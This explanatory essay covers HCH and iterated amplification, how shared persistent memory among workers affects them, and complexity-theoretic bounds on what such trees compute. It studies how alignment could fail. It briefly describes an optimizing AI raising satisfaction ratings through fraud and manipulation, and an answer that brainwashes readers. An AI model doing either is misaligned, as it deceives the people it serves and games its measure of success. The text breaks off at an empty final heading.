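# HCH and iterated amplification with shared persistent memory

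## HCH, iterated amplification and why each worker sees so little

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a person answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers as that same person would if they had access to the same machine. This gives a tree of people in which each person can break a question into smaller ones and pass those to copies of themselves. Iterated amplification is a method of training AI systems to give the answers that such a tree would give. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed both ideas. He published the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*.

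HCH and iterated amplification address a problem of supervision. Training a machine-learning system requires some way to tell good performance from bad. A program can keep score in a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to harder cases such as designing a public transit system. Human judgments of such a design may be far from the best possible, and its long-term results take about ten years to appear.

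The usual workaround is to train on a stand-in that is easy to measure, which makes optimization a worry. Optimization means searching through possible actions or outcomes for ones that score well by some standard. For example, a system might search for whatever raises its users' satisfaction ratings. High ratings often accompany real benefit, but a thorough enough search may also find ways to get them through fraud and manipulation. In the worst case, the search serves a standard that the people in charge neither chose nor would accept, which is what "unaligned optimization" means here. HCH instead uses the judgment of a person who has a great deal of help as its standard.

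### A question and six workers

Christiano calls the person Hugh. When Hugh consults the machine, he is in effect consulting another Hugh, who has his own machine. Each Hugh who handles a piece of the work is a worker, and in a practical version the worker may be a model that imitates a human. Christiano offered HCH as his best way at the time to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

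The consulting has to stop somewhere. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody in it does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, suggested that Hugh answer the questions he can and split the ones he finds too complicated. The process then ends as long as the pieces keep getting smaller. Christiano agreed that without some such guarantee, the definition does not single out one HCH, because several patterns of answering may satisfy it and some of them could be bad. Another commenter, cousin_it, had suggested a bad one, in which an answer brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer.

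The non-profit Ought, which studied whether real people can work this way, uses multiplication as its example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The top worker has to find 351 × 5019 and can ask, among other things, for 300 × 5019. The table shows one way to finish the calculation, with worker 1 at the top, workers 2 to 4 in the middle, and workers 5 and 6 at the bottom.

| Worker | Question received | Sub-questions asked, with the answers | Answer returned |
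|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019? (1,505,700); 50 × 5019? (250,950); 1 × 5019? (5,019) | 1,761,669 |
| 2 | 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019? (15,057) | 1,505,700 |
| 3 | 50 × 5019? | 5 × 5019? (25,095) | 250,950 |
| 4 | 1 × 5019? | none | 5,019 |
| 5 | 3 × 5019? | none | 15,057 |
| 6 | 5 × 5019? | none | 25,095 |

No worker does anything harder than multiplying by a single digit, appending zeros to a number, or adding three numbers. Worker 5 doesn't know what the product of 3 and 5019 is for, and worker 1 receives 1,505,700 without learning how worker 2 calculated it.

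The definition assumes that sub-questions are answered instantly. Ought explains that if answers took time, the whole tree would have only as long to think as its top worker. For real people, who get fifteen minutes each, Ought prefers to solve this by changing workers. One person works until they ask their first sub-question, and a new person takes over when the answer comes back, with only the written notes. Anything the first person had in mind but did not write down is lost. Workers in this literature are therefore short-lived, and each one's role is closer to a single step of thought than to an employee's job.

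### The training loop

Nobody could run such a tree at a useful size. If every worker asks *k* sub-questions and there are *n* levels, the number of workers is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹. Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the example of having a hundred fast copies of yourself as assistants, each of whom could have a hundred more. With *k* = 100, three levels require 10,101 workers, and five levels require about 101 million.

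Iterated amplification avoids the expense by building only one level at a time. Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the loop with the example of a personal assistant. A human overseer has a model that can do an assistant's ordinary tasks, and runs many copies of it. One copy looks for a time for the weekly meeting, another works out what to order for lunch, another balances the budget, and the overseer puts the results together. This is the amplification step, and the overseer with copies should do better than either the overseer or the model alone. Distillation comes next: the developers train one fast model to reproduce what the overseer and the copies produced together. Copies of the new model then take the place of the old ones, and the loop begins again. Writing H for the human and X for the model,

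X₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₜ)).

The multiplication example shows how the levels build up. At the start X₀ answers at random, so the human ignores it and works alone, and X₁ learns to answer questions a human can answer unaided, such as 3 × 5019. In the next round the human reduces 300 × 5019 to that question, X₁ answers it, and X₂ learns to give 1,505,700 directly. One round later the human splits 351 × 5019 into three parts that X₂ can handle, and X₃ learns to return 1,761,669 without splitting the problem. If distillation lost nothing, the model after *n* rounds would answer as a tree with *n* levels would. HCH is the idealised limit of this series, where another round changes nothing and X = Amplify(H, X). Real training loses something every round, so the tree is better seen as a target than as a description of the trained model.

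All this assumes that people can split a task into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person might divide into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two could interact. Further splitting would eventually lead to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

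The first experiments did not test that assumption. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in the human's place. In one problem, the model had to predict where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 64 times, and the algorithm split 2*k* shuffles into *k* shuffles followed by *k* more. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The algorithm had to show how to split a question only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. So the loop can be stable with no outside score to guide it, at least when good ways of splitting the problem are known. The experiments don't show whether people can divide up messy questions, and some researchers think the method would never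 get far. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, writes that he has always doubted that any of these algorithms would work very well, though he thinks some of the safety ideas developed alongside them are worth rescuing.

Distillation trains the model to imitate the tree's answers, but not how the tree reached them. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition, and that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it. X₃, for example, may have learned a shortcut that does the multiplication without splitting it up. They regard this as a strength, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it whole. But it complicates safety, because a person could read and approve every step in the table and still know nothing about what happens inside the model that learned from the result.

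This is why Cotra separately requires that distillation not introduce misaligned optimization and that amplification not introduce it. Shared memory is part of how workers collaborate, so it primarily affects amplification. Even a complete solution for amplification would leave the problem of distillation unsolved.

### Isolation

Workers in the basic tree are isolated, which means that only the question a worker receives and the answers to its own sub-questions can affect it. Worker 3 cannot look at worker 2's notes, even though both are working on the same product and could probably help each other.

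Suppose worker 5 makes a mistake and returns 15,067. Worker 2 adds two zeros and returns 1,506,700, and worker 1 returns 1,762,669, which is wrong by a thousand. The work of workers 3, 4 and 6 is unchanged. Someone could find the mistake by starting at the top and checking each answer against its sub-answers, following a single path down to worker 5. Isolation limits which workers a mistake can affect, but the final result is still wrong because a careless parent will pass the mistake on.

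It also makes a worker's duties easy to state. Ought writes: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Ought notes that once a worker can change things in distant parts of the tree without going through its parent, it is less clear what the worker should be doing. It is also less clear whom the worker should be helping.

Because each worker sees so little, workers repeat a great deal of work. In a comment under Christiano's post, Vaniver gives the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh cannot prove, but could if he had three lemmas (smaller results to build on), so he asks for each of them. The copy of Hugh who gets the first lemma would need three smaller ones, and the copy who gets the first of those sees a proof and writes it down. Messages pass up and down the tree, mostly when a worker starts or finishes. If the same small lemma is useful in many branches,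 workers may prove it thousands of times, because nobody in one branch can find out what has already been done in another.

Ought accepted that each worker sees so little partly for safety and partly for a practical reason. People's thinking becomes usable training data when they do it in explicit steps and narrow contexts. Ought describes its project as an attempt to solve hard problems with small, mostly context-free contributions from people "who don't know the big picture".

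### The hope

The safety argument also depends on corrigibility. A corrigible worker or AI system honestly tries to help the person in charge, including by helping them notice and correct mistakes. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano writes that he would want such a system to help him find out whether he built the right AI, keep him informed, avoid unpleasant surprises and leave him in effective control. In his simplest example, the system turns off when its overseer presses the off button, because that is what the overseer wants.

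Christiano finds corrigibility appealing because it does not have to be perfect at the start. A system with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would want that idea refined, and so it will help refine it. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. As people combine systems into larger ones, the systems' aims may drift, but he expects the combined system to keep correcting the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. He warns that the post is rambling and that the argument is "not at all formal", so it should be given only the weight of an informal argument.

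The hope is that a tree of corrigible workers will be about as trustworthy as the workers themselves. Each worker takes a step small enough for a person to understand and to see whether it was reasonable, and receives only a question from one such worker and answers from others. No step then contains a bad aim, and there seems to be nowhere else for one to get in. In Cotra's version, which covers a single round, each copy keeps making each decision as a human assistant would, so the group as a whole may stay aligned with what the overseer wants. If that holds for one round, and distillation does no damage, the same reasoning applies to the next.

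Even with isolation, this falls short of a proof. Ought raises the possibility that every worker does its best with what it can see, no single action looks like a mistake, and the computation still goes wrong because nobody sees enough of it to notice. Christiano also acknowledged from the start that the more guarded the human is, the more likely the system is to reflect their interests, but the less it can do.

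That tension has moved the design away from strict isolation. When cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each worker had one day and ten questions, Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided the workers could use pointers. These are short labels for stored data that one worker can pass to another without looking at the data itself. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. Other descriptions of this stronger tree, called strong HCH, go further and give the workers a shared memory.

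With a shared memory, a worker can read what workers other than its parent and children wrote, and can leave notes for workers it will never deal with. Worker 3 could look up what worker 5 found, and no one would need to prove a lemma twice. But a wrong figure or a persuasive bad idea could spread the same way. Even if each step were as small as before and each worker as honest, the whole system might not be as trustworthy as its parts.

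## What counts as shared persistent memory

Two designs are called strong HCH. In Christiano's, a worker can return to a sub-worker it has already consulted and can give other workers a pointer to that sub-worker. Alex Zhu, who wrote a guide to Christiano's research, describes a tree in which workers can also read and write a memory they all share. An argument that Christiano's version is safe may not apply to Zhu's, because shared memory lets a worker influence others without any workers in between relaying the message.

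### Two versions of strong HCH

In weak HCH, the basic version, a sub-worker is gone once it has answered. If worker 1 in the multiplication example wants to know how worker 2 arrived at 1,505,700, it has to ask a new worker, who has no memory of the calculation. Ought explains that this limit can be removed by making the creation of a sub-worker and the sending of a message separate actions, and credits the idea to Christiano's post *Strong HCH*. Worker 1 gets a pointer, @1, to a worker that has not yet received a message. It sends 300 × 5019 to @1 and gets back the answer and a new pointer, @2, to the same worker in its state just after answering. Worker 1 can then ask @2 how it did the calculation, and gets an explanation and a third pointer, @3.

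The old pointers still work. @1 leads to a worker who has seen nothing, and @2 leads to one who remembers the multiplication but not the follow-up question. Worker 1 could also include @2 in a message to worker 3, who could then ask what 3 × 5019 came to. That question would create another version of worker 2 without changing the one @2 points to, so worker 3 can get information from worker 2 but can't store any there for others who hold @2.

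Zhu (2018) goes further in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, where workers in strong HCH can "communicate with each other directly, and read and write to some shared external memory". Zhu refers readers to Christiano's post, as if the two descriptions matched. Christiano had asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts, and he endorsed the final FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. It is hard to tell whether he also had shared memory in mind or considered it one of those small points.

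The label "HCH" is ambiguous too. According to Zhu, most people took it to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. A remark about HCH from those years could be about any of three designs. For example, when Christiano guessed that a tree could start without calculus and reach general relativity, he assumed pointers but didn't mention a common memory.

Zhu's reason for the memory is that some tasks need a lot of accumulated knowledge. One question in the FAQ is how the HCH of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where the shared memory would hold what the workers had learned.

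Zhu writes that weak HCH could do the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States'. One worker makes some progress on a question and passes it to another, so the tree can imitate one person thinking for a very long time, then a team of such people, then a corporation made of teams. Knowledge can build up this way, but all of it has to travel in questions and answers that are each short enough for one worker to read. Shared memory removes this bottleneck because a worker could look up the one result it needs, even if the workers above it didn't know the result existed.

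A shared memory doesn't give any worker more time to study. When Christiano made his guess about general relativity, the commenter cousin_it replied under his post that one day is not enough even to get fluent with calculus, and asked what people at each level of the tree would do all day. Nobody in the thread addressed the question.

Zhu answers that the workers could carry out the steps of a larger thinking system, "much like ants in an ant colony", without becoming experts themselves. For example, one worker might find a rule in the memory for multiplying by the exponent and then lowering the exponent by one. It could use the rule to turn 5*t*² into 10*t* without knowing that it had worked out a speed from a distance. Other workers would have discovered the rule, checked it and written down when to use it. The knowledge of calculus would then belong to the whole system, and perhaps to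 no single worker.

The FAQ does not explain how any of this would be organised, including who may overwrite an entry, how a worker would find the right rule among millions, and what happens when two entries disagree. Zhu admits to being "somewhat confused" about the details and asks for a more fleshed-out implementation.

### From notes to lasting workspaces

Ought's taxonomy is much more specific about mechanisms, and it builds them up from very little. The simplest is a chain of workers who leave notes. If *x* is the task and H is a person with fifteen minutes, three people in a row compute

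f(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The number in each bracket is how many calls remain. The innermost person goes first, with only a placeholder to start from, and writes a partial answer. Each later person gets the task and the previous person's partial answer, and the last one returns the result. A thousand people working in sequence for fifteen minutes each can put in 250 hours of thought, but the notes can never grow beyond what one person can read and add to in fifteen minutes.

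Pointers relax that limit. Without them, Ought points out, the system couldn't even sort a list of a million items, because the list would be too long to show to the first worker. With pointers, a worker can open only the part it needs. A book, for instance, can be a few sentences followed by a pointer to the rest. A worker summarising it reads those sentences and hands the rest to a sub-worker. The data behind a pointer is immutable, so sorting a list produces a second list with its own label and leaves the original unchanged. Ought prefers this because it keeps a worker's duties simple.

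In Christiano's strong HCH, sub-workers can be resumed to answer follow-up messages, which is a problem when the workers are real people. A computer can save a program's state and restart it repeatedly, but nobody can do that with a person's state of mind. Ought's solution relies on the workspace, the page where a worker sees its question, its sub-questions and their answers. A new person answers the follow-up message using the contents of the first person's workspace, just as a new person answers each sub-question.

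Ought also considers letting workers edit a workspace instead of only adding to it. The workspace could have named slots, for example, so that a worker can ask a sub-question and have the reply replace whatever was in slot A. Editing keeps the workspace short, which is useful because Ought wants the part that a worker sees to have a fixed size. But a person who had worked on it from the start would remember what they had deleted, while a newcomer sees only the latest revision. Ought suggests that it may be best to stop pretending that one continuous person is at work, and instead give each person fifteen minutes to make one change.

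Even an editable workspace closes when its worker sends a reply, so nobody can correct a bad answer afterward. In the last of these designs, workspaces stay open after producing an answer. Each begins with an empty answer, and the system repeatedly prompts people to make a small improvement or pass.

Suppose worker 5 has again returned 15,067 for 3 × 5019. Later, another person opens that workspace and corrects the figure to 15,057. The system updates the figure in worker 2's workspace and marks that workspace as stale, meaning that someone needs to review it. The person who reviews it changes 1,506,700 to 1,505,700. This makes worker 1's workspace stale, and the next person there corrects the final product to 1,761,669. The workspaces of workers 3, 4 and 6 stay as they were. Changes also travel downwards, so if someone rewords a sub-question, the workspace that answers it becomes stale.

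This means the system must now decide which workspace to run next. The workers can't choose, since each of them sees only one. Ought thinks that cycling through all the workspaces repeatedly may be good enough if the only concern is that the answers eventually become good, but that a cleverer order could save a lot of work. It tentatively plans to give each new workspace a small budget of human time, which the parent could raise later. Raising the budget would also mark the workspace as stale.

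### Four questions to ask of a store

All of these could pass for memory, but they differ a lot in how far one worker's writing can reach. Four questions help to sort them:

- Who can read an entry?
- Who can write one?
- Can an entry change in place?
- How long does it last: one call to a worker, one question put to the whole tree, or across questions?

A store is shared if workers other than an entry's author and the author's parent and children can read the entry. It is persistent if the entry lasts beyond the author's step. At least some of the content must also come from the workers, or the store would not be a memory of anything they did. People who take turns at the same workspace count as one worker here, because Ought uses them to stand in for one person.

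| Store | Who can read an entry | Who can write one | Can it change in place? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for a successor | The next worker in the chain | The worker before | No | One call, unless the successor copies it |
| Data behind pointers | Anyone who receives the pointer | Its author, once | No | One question |
| Resumable sub-workers | Anyone who receives the pointer can ask | Each message makes a new version | No | One question |
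| Editable workspace | Whoever is working there | Whoever is working there | Yes | Until the reply |
| Lasting workspace | Whoever is working there; its parent sees the answer | Whoever is working there | Yes | One question or longer |
| Zhu's shared memory | Any worker | Any worker | Not stated | Not stated |

The lasting workspaces count as persistent but not shared. A correction can spread through the whole tree, but only one workspace at a time, and nobody in worker 3's branch can open worker 2's workspace. The workspaces can also outlast a single question. For conversations, Ought suggests rerunning the whole computation after each user message. With lasting workspaces, only those that depend on the new message become stale, and the rest of the earlier work carries over.

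Data behind pointers is shared and persistent in a narrow way. Worker 5 could write out a table of multiples of 5019 and return a pointer to it. Worker 2 could pass the pointer up to worker 1, who could pass it down to worker 3, who opens the table. Worker 3 has then read something written by a worker that is neither its parent nor its child, and workers 1 and 2 may never have looked at it. In weak HCH, they could have passed on the text of the table, but each would then have had it in front of them. So Christiano's strong HCH already contains a small shared store. It is small because a worker can only open what somebody chose to hand over.

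Zhu's memory drops that condition. Ought's series doesn't include a memory of this kind, because its pointers lead to fixed versions and its edits stay inside one workspace. To get a memory that any worker can change and any other can read, a designer would have to combine pointers with edits, for example by using a pointer to a workspace that keeps changing after the pointer is sent.

Ought comes closest when it discusses the world outside the tree. Workers might need to use a computer that keeps its state for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought rules out giving all of them direct access because they would interfere with each other. One of its proposals is a pointer, &1, that nobody can copy. A worker who passes &1 to a sub-worker no longer has it. Sending a message to the computer uses up &1, and the reply includes a new pointer, &2. The computer is still a shared persistent memory, since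 a later worker in another branch can read a file that an earlier worker saved. But only one worker can access it at a time, and it is always clear who changed it last.

### Four hard cases

**A cache of past answers** saves each worker's response and reuses it when the same question comes up again. This would stop the tree from proving the same lemma thousands of times. The cache is a shared store by the definition above because an answer from one branch turns up in another. Every worker writes to it by answering, and it can last as long as its owners like.

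A cache is a very limited kind of memory. A worker sees only its question and the replies to its sub-questions. If workers always respond in the same way to the same input, a saved answer is the same as a new worker's answer would be, and it contains nothing that neighbouring workers found out. Ought therefore treats caching as a way to save labour that does not affect what the tree can do in theory. The savings can be large when workers use pointers. If a worker decides on the next step in counting a list without opening the pointer to its contents, the system can reuse that decision for any other list.

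Real workers don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a cache does change the results. Suppose a thousand branches need 3 × 5019, and a worker gets it wrong one time in a hundred. Without a cache, about ten branches receive a wrong answer. With a cache, there is a 99% chance that none do and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but asking several workers and comparing their replies no longer helps, because they all return the same saved answer. Ought also mentions training a system to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. A cache that used such a system could return the answer to a slightly different question.

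**A library fixed in advance** is common reference material, not a memory. Every worker can read it, and it lasts across questions, but no worker can write to it, so worker 2 cannot use it to tell worker 3 anything. An error in a textbook could still mislead every worker who consulted it. A library would solve part of the rocket problem, because it could include a calculus textbook. It would not help with results that nobody had written down before the tree started work, and Zhu's memory would matter most for those results.

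**A web page that workers can edit** is the clearest case of shared persistent memory, even though it sits outside the tree. Any worker can read or change it, and it is still there when the next question arrives. Ought is willing to treat Google or Wikipedia searches as lookups in a fixed source if the information changes slowly compared with the time it takes to solve the problem. That stops being reasonable once the workers edit the page themselves, because worker 3 might correct a figure a minute after worker 2 reads it, and worker 2 would go on using the old one.

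Many such sites keep every past version of a page, but they are still mutable for workers who use the page's ordinary address. That address leads to the newest version, so two workers who use it may read different text without knowing it. The address of a saved version always leads to the same text, so it behaves like one of Ought's pointers.

**Model weights updated by distillation** carry knowledge across questions and affect every worker. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. If this round's workers derive some calculus, distillation may produce workers for the next round who already know it. This gives the trained system another way to accumulate what a rocket builder needs. HCH itself has no such updates, because every worker in it is the same Hugh.

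Weights don't count as a shared store because workers can't look up entries in them or choose to write any, and the weights stay fixed while the tree is answering a question. Distillation updates them, whereas iterated amplification most resembles HCH during the amplification step, as Zhu explains. But developers could easily carry stored entries into the weights by training the next model on whatever the workers had left in a shared store. A bad entry might then keep affecting every later worker even after it was deleted from the store.

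## What a tree can compute with and without memory

A shared store lets workers who each see a single symbol run any computer program. Without a store, what they can compute is limited, but the limit is very high because workers can recompute what they can't look up.

### Adding one without knowing it

Suppose a store holds the binary number 1011, which is 11 in ordinary notation, with one digit in each of four cells. Every worker follows the same two instructions:

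- If your cell contains 1, change it to 0 and call a new worker to the cell on the left.
- If your cell contains 0 or is blank, change it to 1 and report that the job is finished.

The first worker starts at the right-hand end.

| Worker | Cell | Digit found | Digit written | Next | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | Calls B to cell 3 | 1010 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | Calls C to cell 2 | 1000 |
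| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | Finished | 1100 |

After three steps the store holds 1100, which is binary for 12. The workers have added one, but none of them needs to know that. Worker B sees a 1 and two instructions, and can follow them without knowing that the cells represent a number.

The example is a small Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a Turing machine as an idealised device with unlimited time and storage that writes and erases symbols in cells along a paper tape, "much as a human computing agent manipulates pencil marks on paper". The machine also has a state, a short label that determines which of its rules apply. The example needs only one state, roughly "still carrying". For a longer task, each worker would pass the current state to the next.

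Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any program written on their tape. Workers who imitate a universal machine therefore never need new instructions, because the program is in the store with the data. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) used a language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to imitate a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, whose rules fit in a table of 30 entries. With an external memory and a fixed set of prompts, the model reproduced the machine's behaviour exactly, without further training.

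Schuurmans also points out that without the memory, a model is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, if it always gives the same response to the same input and can read only a limited amount of text. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can also simulate a universal Turing machine unaided, without a separate database, if it can keep writing without limit. The text it has already written then serves as the tape.

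The instructions above refer to cells by relative position, such as "the cell on the left", rather than by number. Ought suggests a similar arrangement for its workers, in which the tape is a doubly linked list. Each cell contains a symbol and pointers to the cells before and after it, so workers can move in both directions.

Links also solve a problem with numbered addresses, which get longer as the store grows. Seven binary digits are enough to number 100 cells, but a million cells need 20, and in a large enough store the addresses would be too long for a worker to read. With links, a worker sees a symbol and the labels "left" and "right", however long the tape is. This matters for the claim that workers can run any program at all, but it would hardly matter in practice, since 100 binary digits can number more cells than anyone could build.

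### Measuring what a tree can do

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares several alignment proposals by the hardest problems they could solve in principle. The method comes from earlier work by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues on debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Hubinger replaces the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

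The worker can also consult a perfectly trained model M, which satisfies M(*q*) = H(*q*, M), as in HCH. The worker's time includes reading M's answers but not the time M takes to compute them.

A design "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human could follow some strategy that would make M's answers correct. The human does not have to be able to check the answers. Each class in the table consists of yes-or-no problems and contains the classes above it.

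| Class | Problems in it | A design that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those a program can solve in polynomial time | A model that imitates one unaided human |
| PSPACE | Those a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Weak HCH, by Hubinger's first proof |
| EXP | Those a program can solve in exponential time, meaning at most about 2 to the power of *n*, *n*² or some other polynomial | Weak HCH, by a later proof |
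| R | Those that some program always answers correctly in the end | Strong HCH with pointers |

One problem in EXP is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in Go, generalised to boards of any size. R contains every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve in principle. It does not contain, for example, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

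### Carrying the tape in the question

Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH uses one worker for each step of a Turing machine. Each worker receives the machine's state, its position and the entire tape, carries out one step, and passes the result on as a sub-question. In the adding example, worker A would receive "1011, at the fourth digit" and ask "1010, at the third digit". The worker who reaches the end returns the answer, and everyone above passes it up unchanged.

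The tree doesn't need a store because workers pass the tape along in their questions. But the tape has to be short enough for one worker to read and copy, so the proof covers only problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which make up the class PSPACE.

Pointers remove that restriction. In Hubinger's proof for strong HCH, a worker receives the current tape symbol, a pointer to everything on its left, and a pointer to everything on its right. The worker only has to open the nearest cell, so the length of the tape doesn't affect how long a step takes, apart from the time to copy out the original problem. The workers can therefore run any program that eventually stops, which means they can solve every problem in R.

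The proof also works if nobody can change stored data in place. A worker that moves left can create a new entry with the symbol it has just written and a pointer to the old right-hand part, which stays unchanged. The immutable pointers in Christiano's version of strong HCH are therefore enough to reach R. The common memory in Zhu's version cannot take the tree beyond R if the workers follow definite procedures and the tree always finishes, because an ordinary computer with enough time and storage could run such a tree as a program.

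### Recomputing the tape

A program that runs for an exponential number of steps may fill a tape too long to write in a question, so Hubinger's first proof could not show that weak HCH goes beyond PSPACE. A commenter under the post sketched a way around this. Hubinger agreed that he had understated what amplification could do and said he was already preparing a similar proof. In both the sketch and Hubinger's new proof, each question covers only a small part of the machine at one moment, so no question has to describe the whole tape.

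Two kinds of question are enough for the adding example:

- What is in cell *j* after *i* steps?
- Is a worker due at cell *j* after *i* steps?

A worker answers the first question by asking what was in cell *j* one step earlier and whether a worker was due there. If no worker was due, the digit has not changed. Otherwise, the instructions determine the new digit. A worker answers the second by asking the same two things about the cell to the right of *j*, since work moves to *j* only when a worker at that neighboring cell finds a 1. When *i* is 0, the original problem gives the answers.

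Suppose the question is what cell 2 contains after three steps. One sub-worker reports that the cell contained 0 after two steps, and another reports that a worker was due there. The instructions turn a 0 into a 1, so the answer is 1. Nobody stored the intermediate results 1010 and 1000. The workers reconstructed the parts they needed by asking about earlier and earlier moments until they got back to 1011.

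A general Turing machine can move both ways and has more states, so a worker needs a few more sub-questions, but still a fixed number. The questions also stay short, because a worker can write the number of any step in a 2¹⁰⁰-step program in about 100 binary digits. If a program runs for at most 2ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where *p* is a polynomial, the numbers *i* and *j* have only about *p*(*n*) digits. The worker at the top asks for the machine's state at a time by which it must have stopped, so weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP.

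Without memory, the tree repeats an enormous number of questions. In the adding example, each question about step *i* leads to two about step *i* − 1, which makes 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1 questions in all. That is 15 for three steps, and about 2.3 quadrillion for 50 steps on a longer number. Only *i*(*i* + 1) + 1 of the questions are distinct, so a cache of past answers would reduce the 50-step case to 2,551 questions. With a shared store, the workers could simply take the 50 steps.

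Language models that call themselves have the same powers. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies models with two extra commands, "call" and "return". A call opens a fresh context (the text the model can see) for a sub-problem, and a return sends back only the answer, as in weak HCH. The paper proves that if each context can hold about *S* symbols, and *S* is at least the length of the problem, such models can solve any problem that can be solved in time exponential in *S*.

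The calls may have to be nested exponentially deep. Yang and colleagues show that with a fixed number of levels, the models can do no more than a single model that periodically summarises its own work. Recursion also doesn't help a model find one fact in a text too long for its context, unless the model has some other way to retrieve the relevant part.

### An upper limit for weak HCH

Hubinger's proofs are all lower bounds, so they leave open whether weak HCH could do more. A matching upper bound exists under fairly mild conditions, and the argument for it is derived here rather than taken from a source. Suppose that every question and answer has at most *m* bits, where *m* is polynomial in the length *n* of the original problem. Suppose also that each worker takes polynomial time and always responds the same way to the same input, and that the tree eventually finishes.

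There are then only 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 possible questions. One clerk could make a table with a row for each and go through it repeatedly. On each pass, the clerk tries to do the worker's job for every unanswered question, using answers already in the table. If a necessary answer is missing, the clerk leaves the row blank until the next pass.

Because the tree finishes, its questions cannot depend on one another in a circle. So until the original question is answered, the tree always contains an unanswered question whose sub-questions all have answers, and each pass fills in the row for at least one such question. The clerk needs at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ passes over 2ᵐ⁺¹ rows, with polynomial work on each row, so the total time is exponential in *m* and the problem is in EXP. Combined with Hubinger's lower bound, this shows that weak HCH under these conditions can solve exactly the problems in EXP.

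Yang and colleagues prove a related limit for AI systems whose sub-tasks each hold a limited amount of text. Such systems cannot solve larger classes of problems with more elaborate controllers around the models than with plain calling and returning. But the paper defines a tool as always giving the same output for the same input. A database that the models can write to may return different results for the same query at different times, so it is not a tool in this sense, and the limit does not apply to a tree with that kind of shared store.

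### Sideways links between branches

People had argued about recomputation before these proofs, in terms closer to ordinary research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticised Christiano's approach in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), and one reader objected in the comments that many hard searches have "wide" state. Someone searching for a good design, for example, has to keep track of where they are, where they have been and what they concluded along the way. If that is too much to pass to a newcomer, short-lived workers may not be able to continue the search.

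The commenter acknowledged that some searches do not have this problem. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as allocating a limited budget, one table of numbers contains everything the next worker needs. A Go program can also examine different lines of play separately if the way it evaluates positions stays fixed during the game.

But if the program improved its intuition as it went along, what it learned in one branch would help in another, and the commenter thought this would require a horizontal link between the branches. The commenter expected important scientific problems to be like this. A scientist with one week might spend all of it catching up on earlier work and disappear before adding anything.

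Christiano replied that a worker who needs something from another branch can rerun that whole branch as a sub-task. This is extremely wasteful, but he said that the hypothetical tree was never meant to be efficient. In training, the distilled model replaces most of the tree, so if it has learned to predict what the other branch would find, the worker can ask it a single question instead of rerunning the branch.

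Christiano also proposed splitting a large state among many workers, so that none of them would have to read it all. "Of course it's an open question whether that works", he added. He asked for examples of scientific understanding that people could not divide up like this. Yudkowsky had suggested calculus in an earlier discussion, but Christiano thought that anything people can write down formally is easy to distribute. He saw intuition as a way to quickly reach conclusions that would take a long time to reach by formal steps.

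The EXP proof supports Christiano's view on whether sideways links are necessary in principle. It also shows how two branches can learn from each other without circular dependence. In the Go example, a worker could ask what the program's intuition was after examining the first 40 lines of play. The answer depends on the answer for the first 39 lines, and so on back to the start, just as the contents of a cell depend on the previous step.

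The proof does not show whether people could do this with real research. It assumes that the same question always gets the same answer, but a second group of scientists might go in a different direction from the first. Recomputation also can't recover information from outside the tree, such as a laboratory measurement, unless somebody recorded it. The commenter's scientist would still need to know what to ask. In the adding example, every worker can use a fixed rule to find the earlier cell that matters, but nobody has such a rule for finding the useful parts of a research programme.

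### What a store adds

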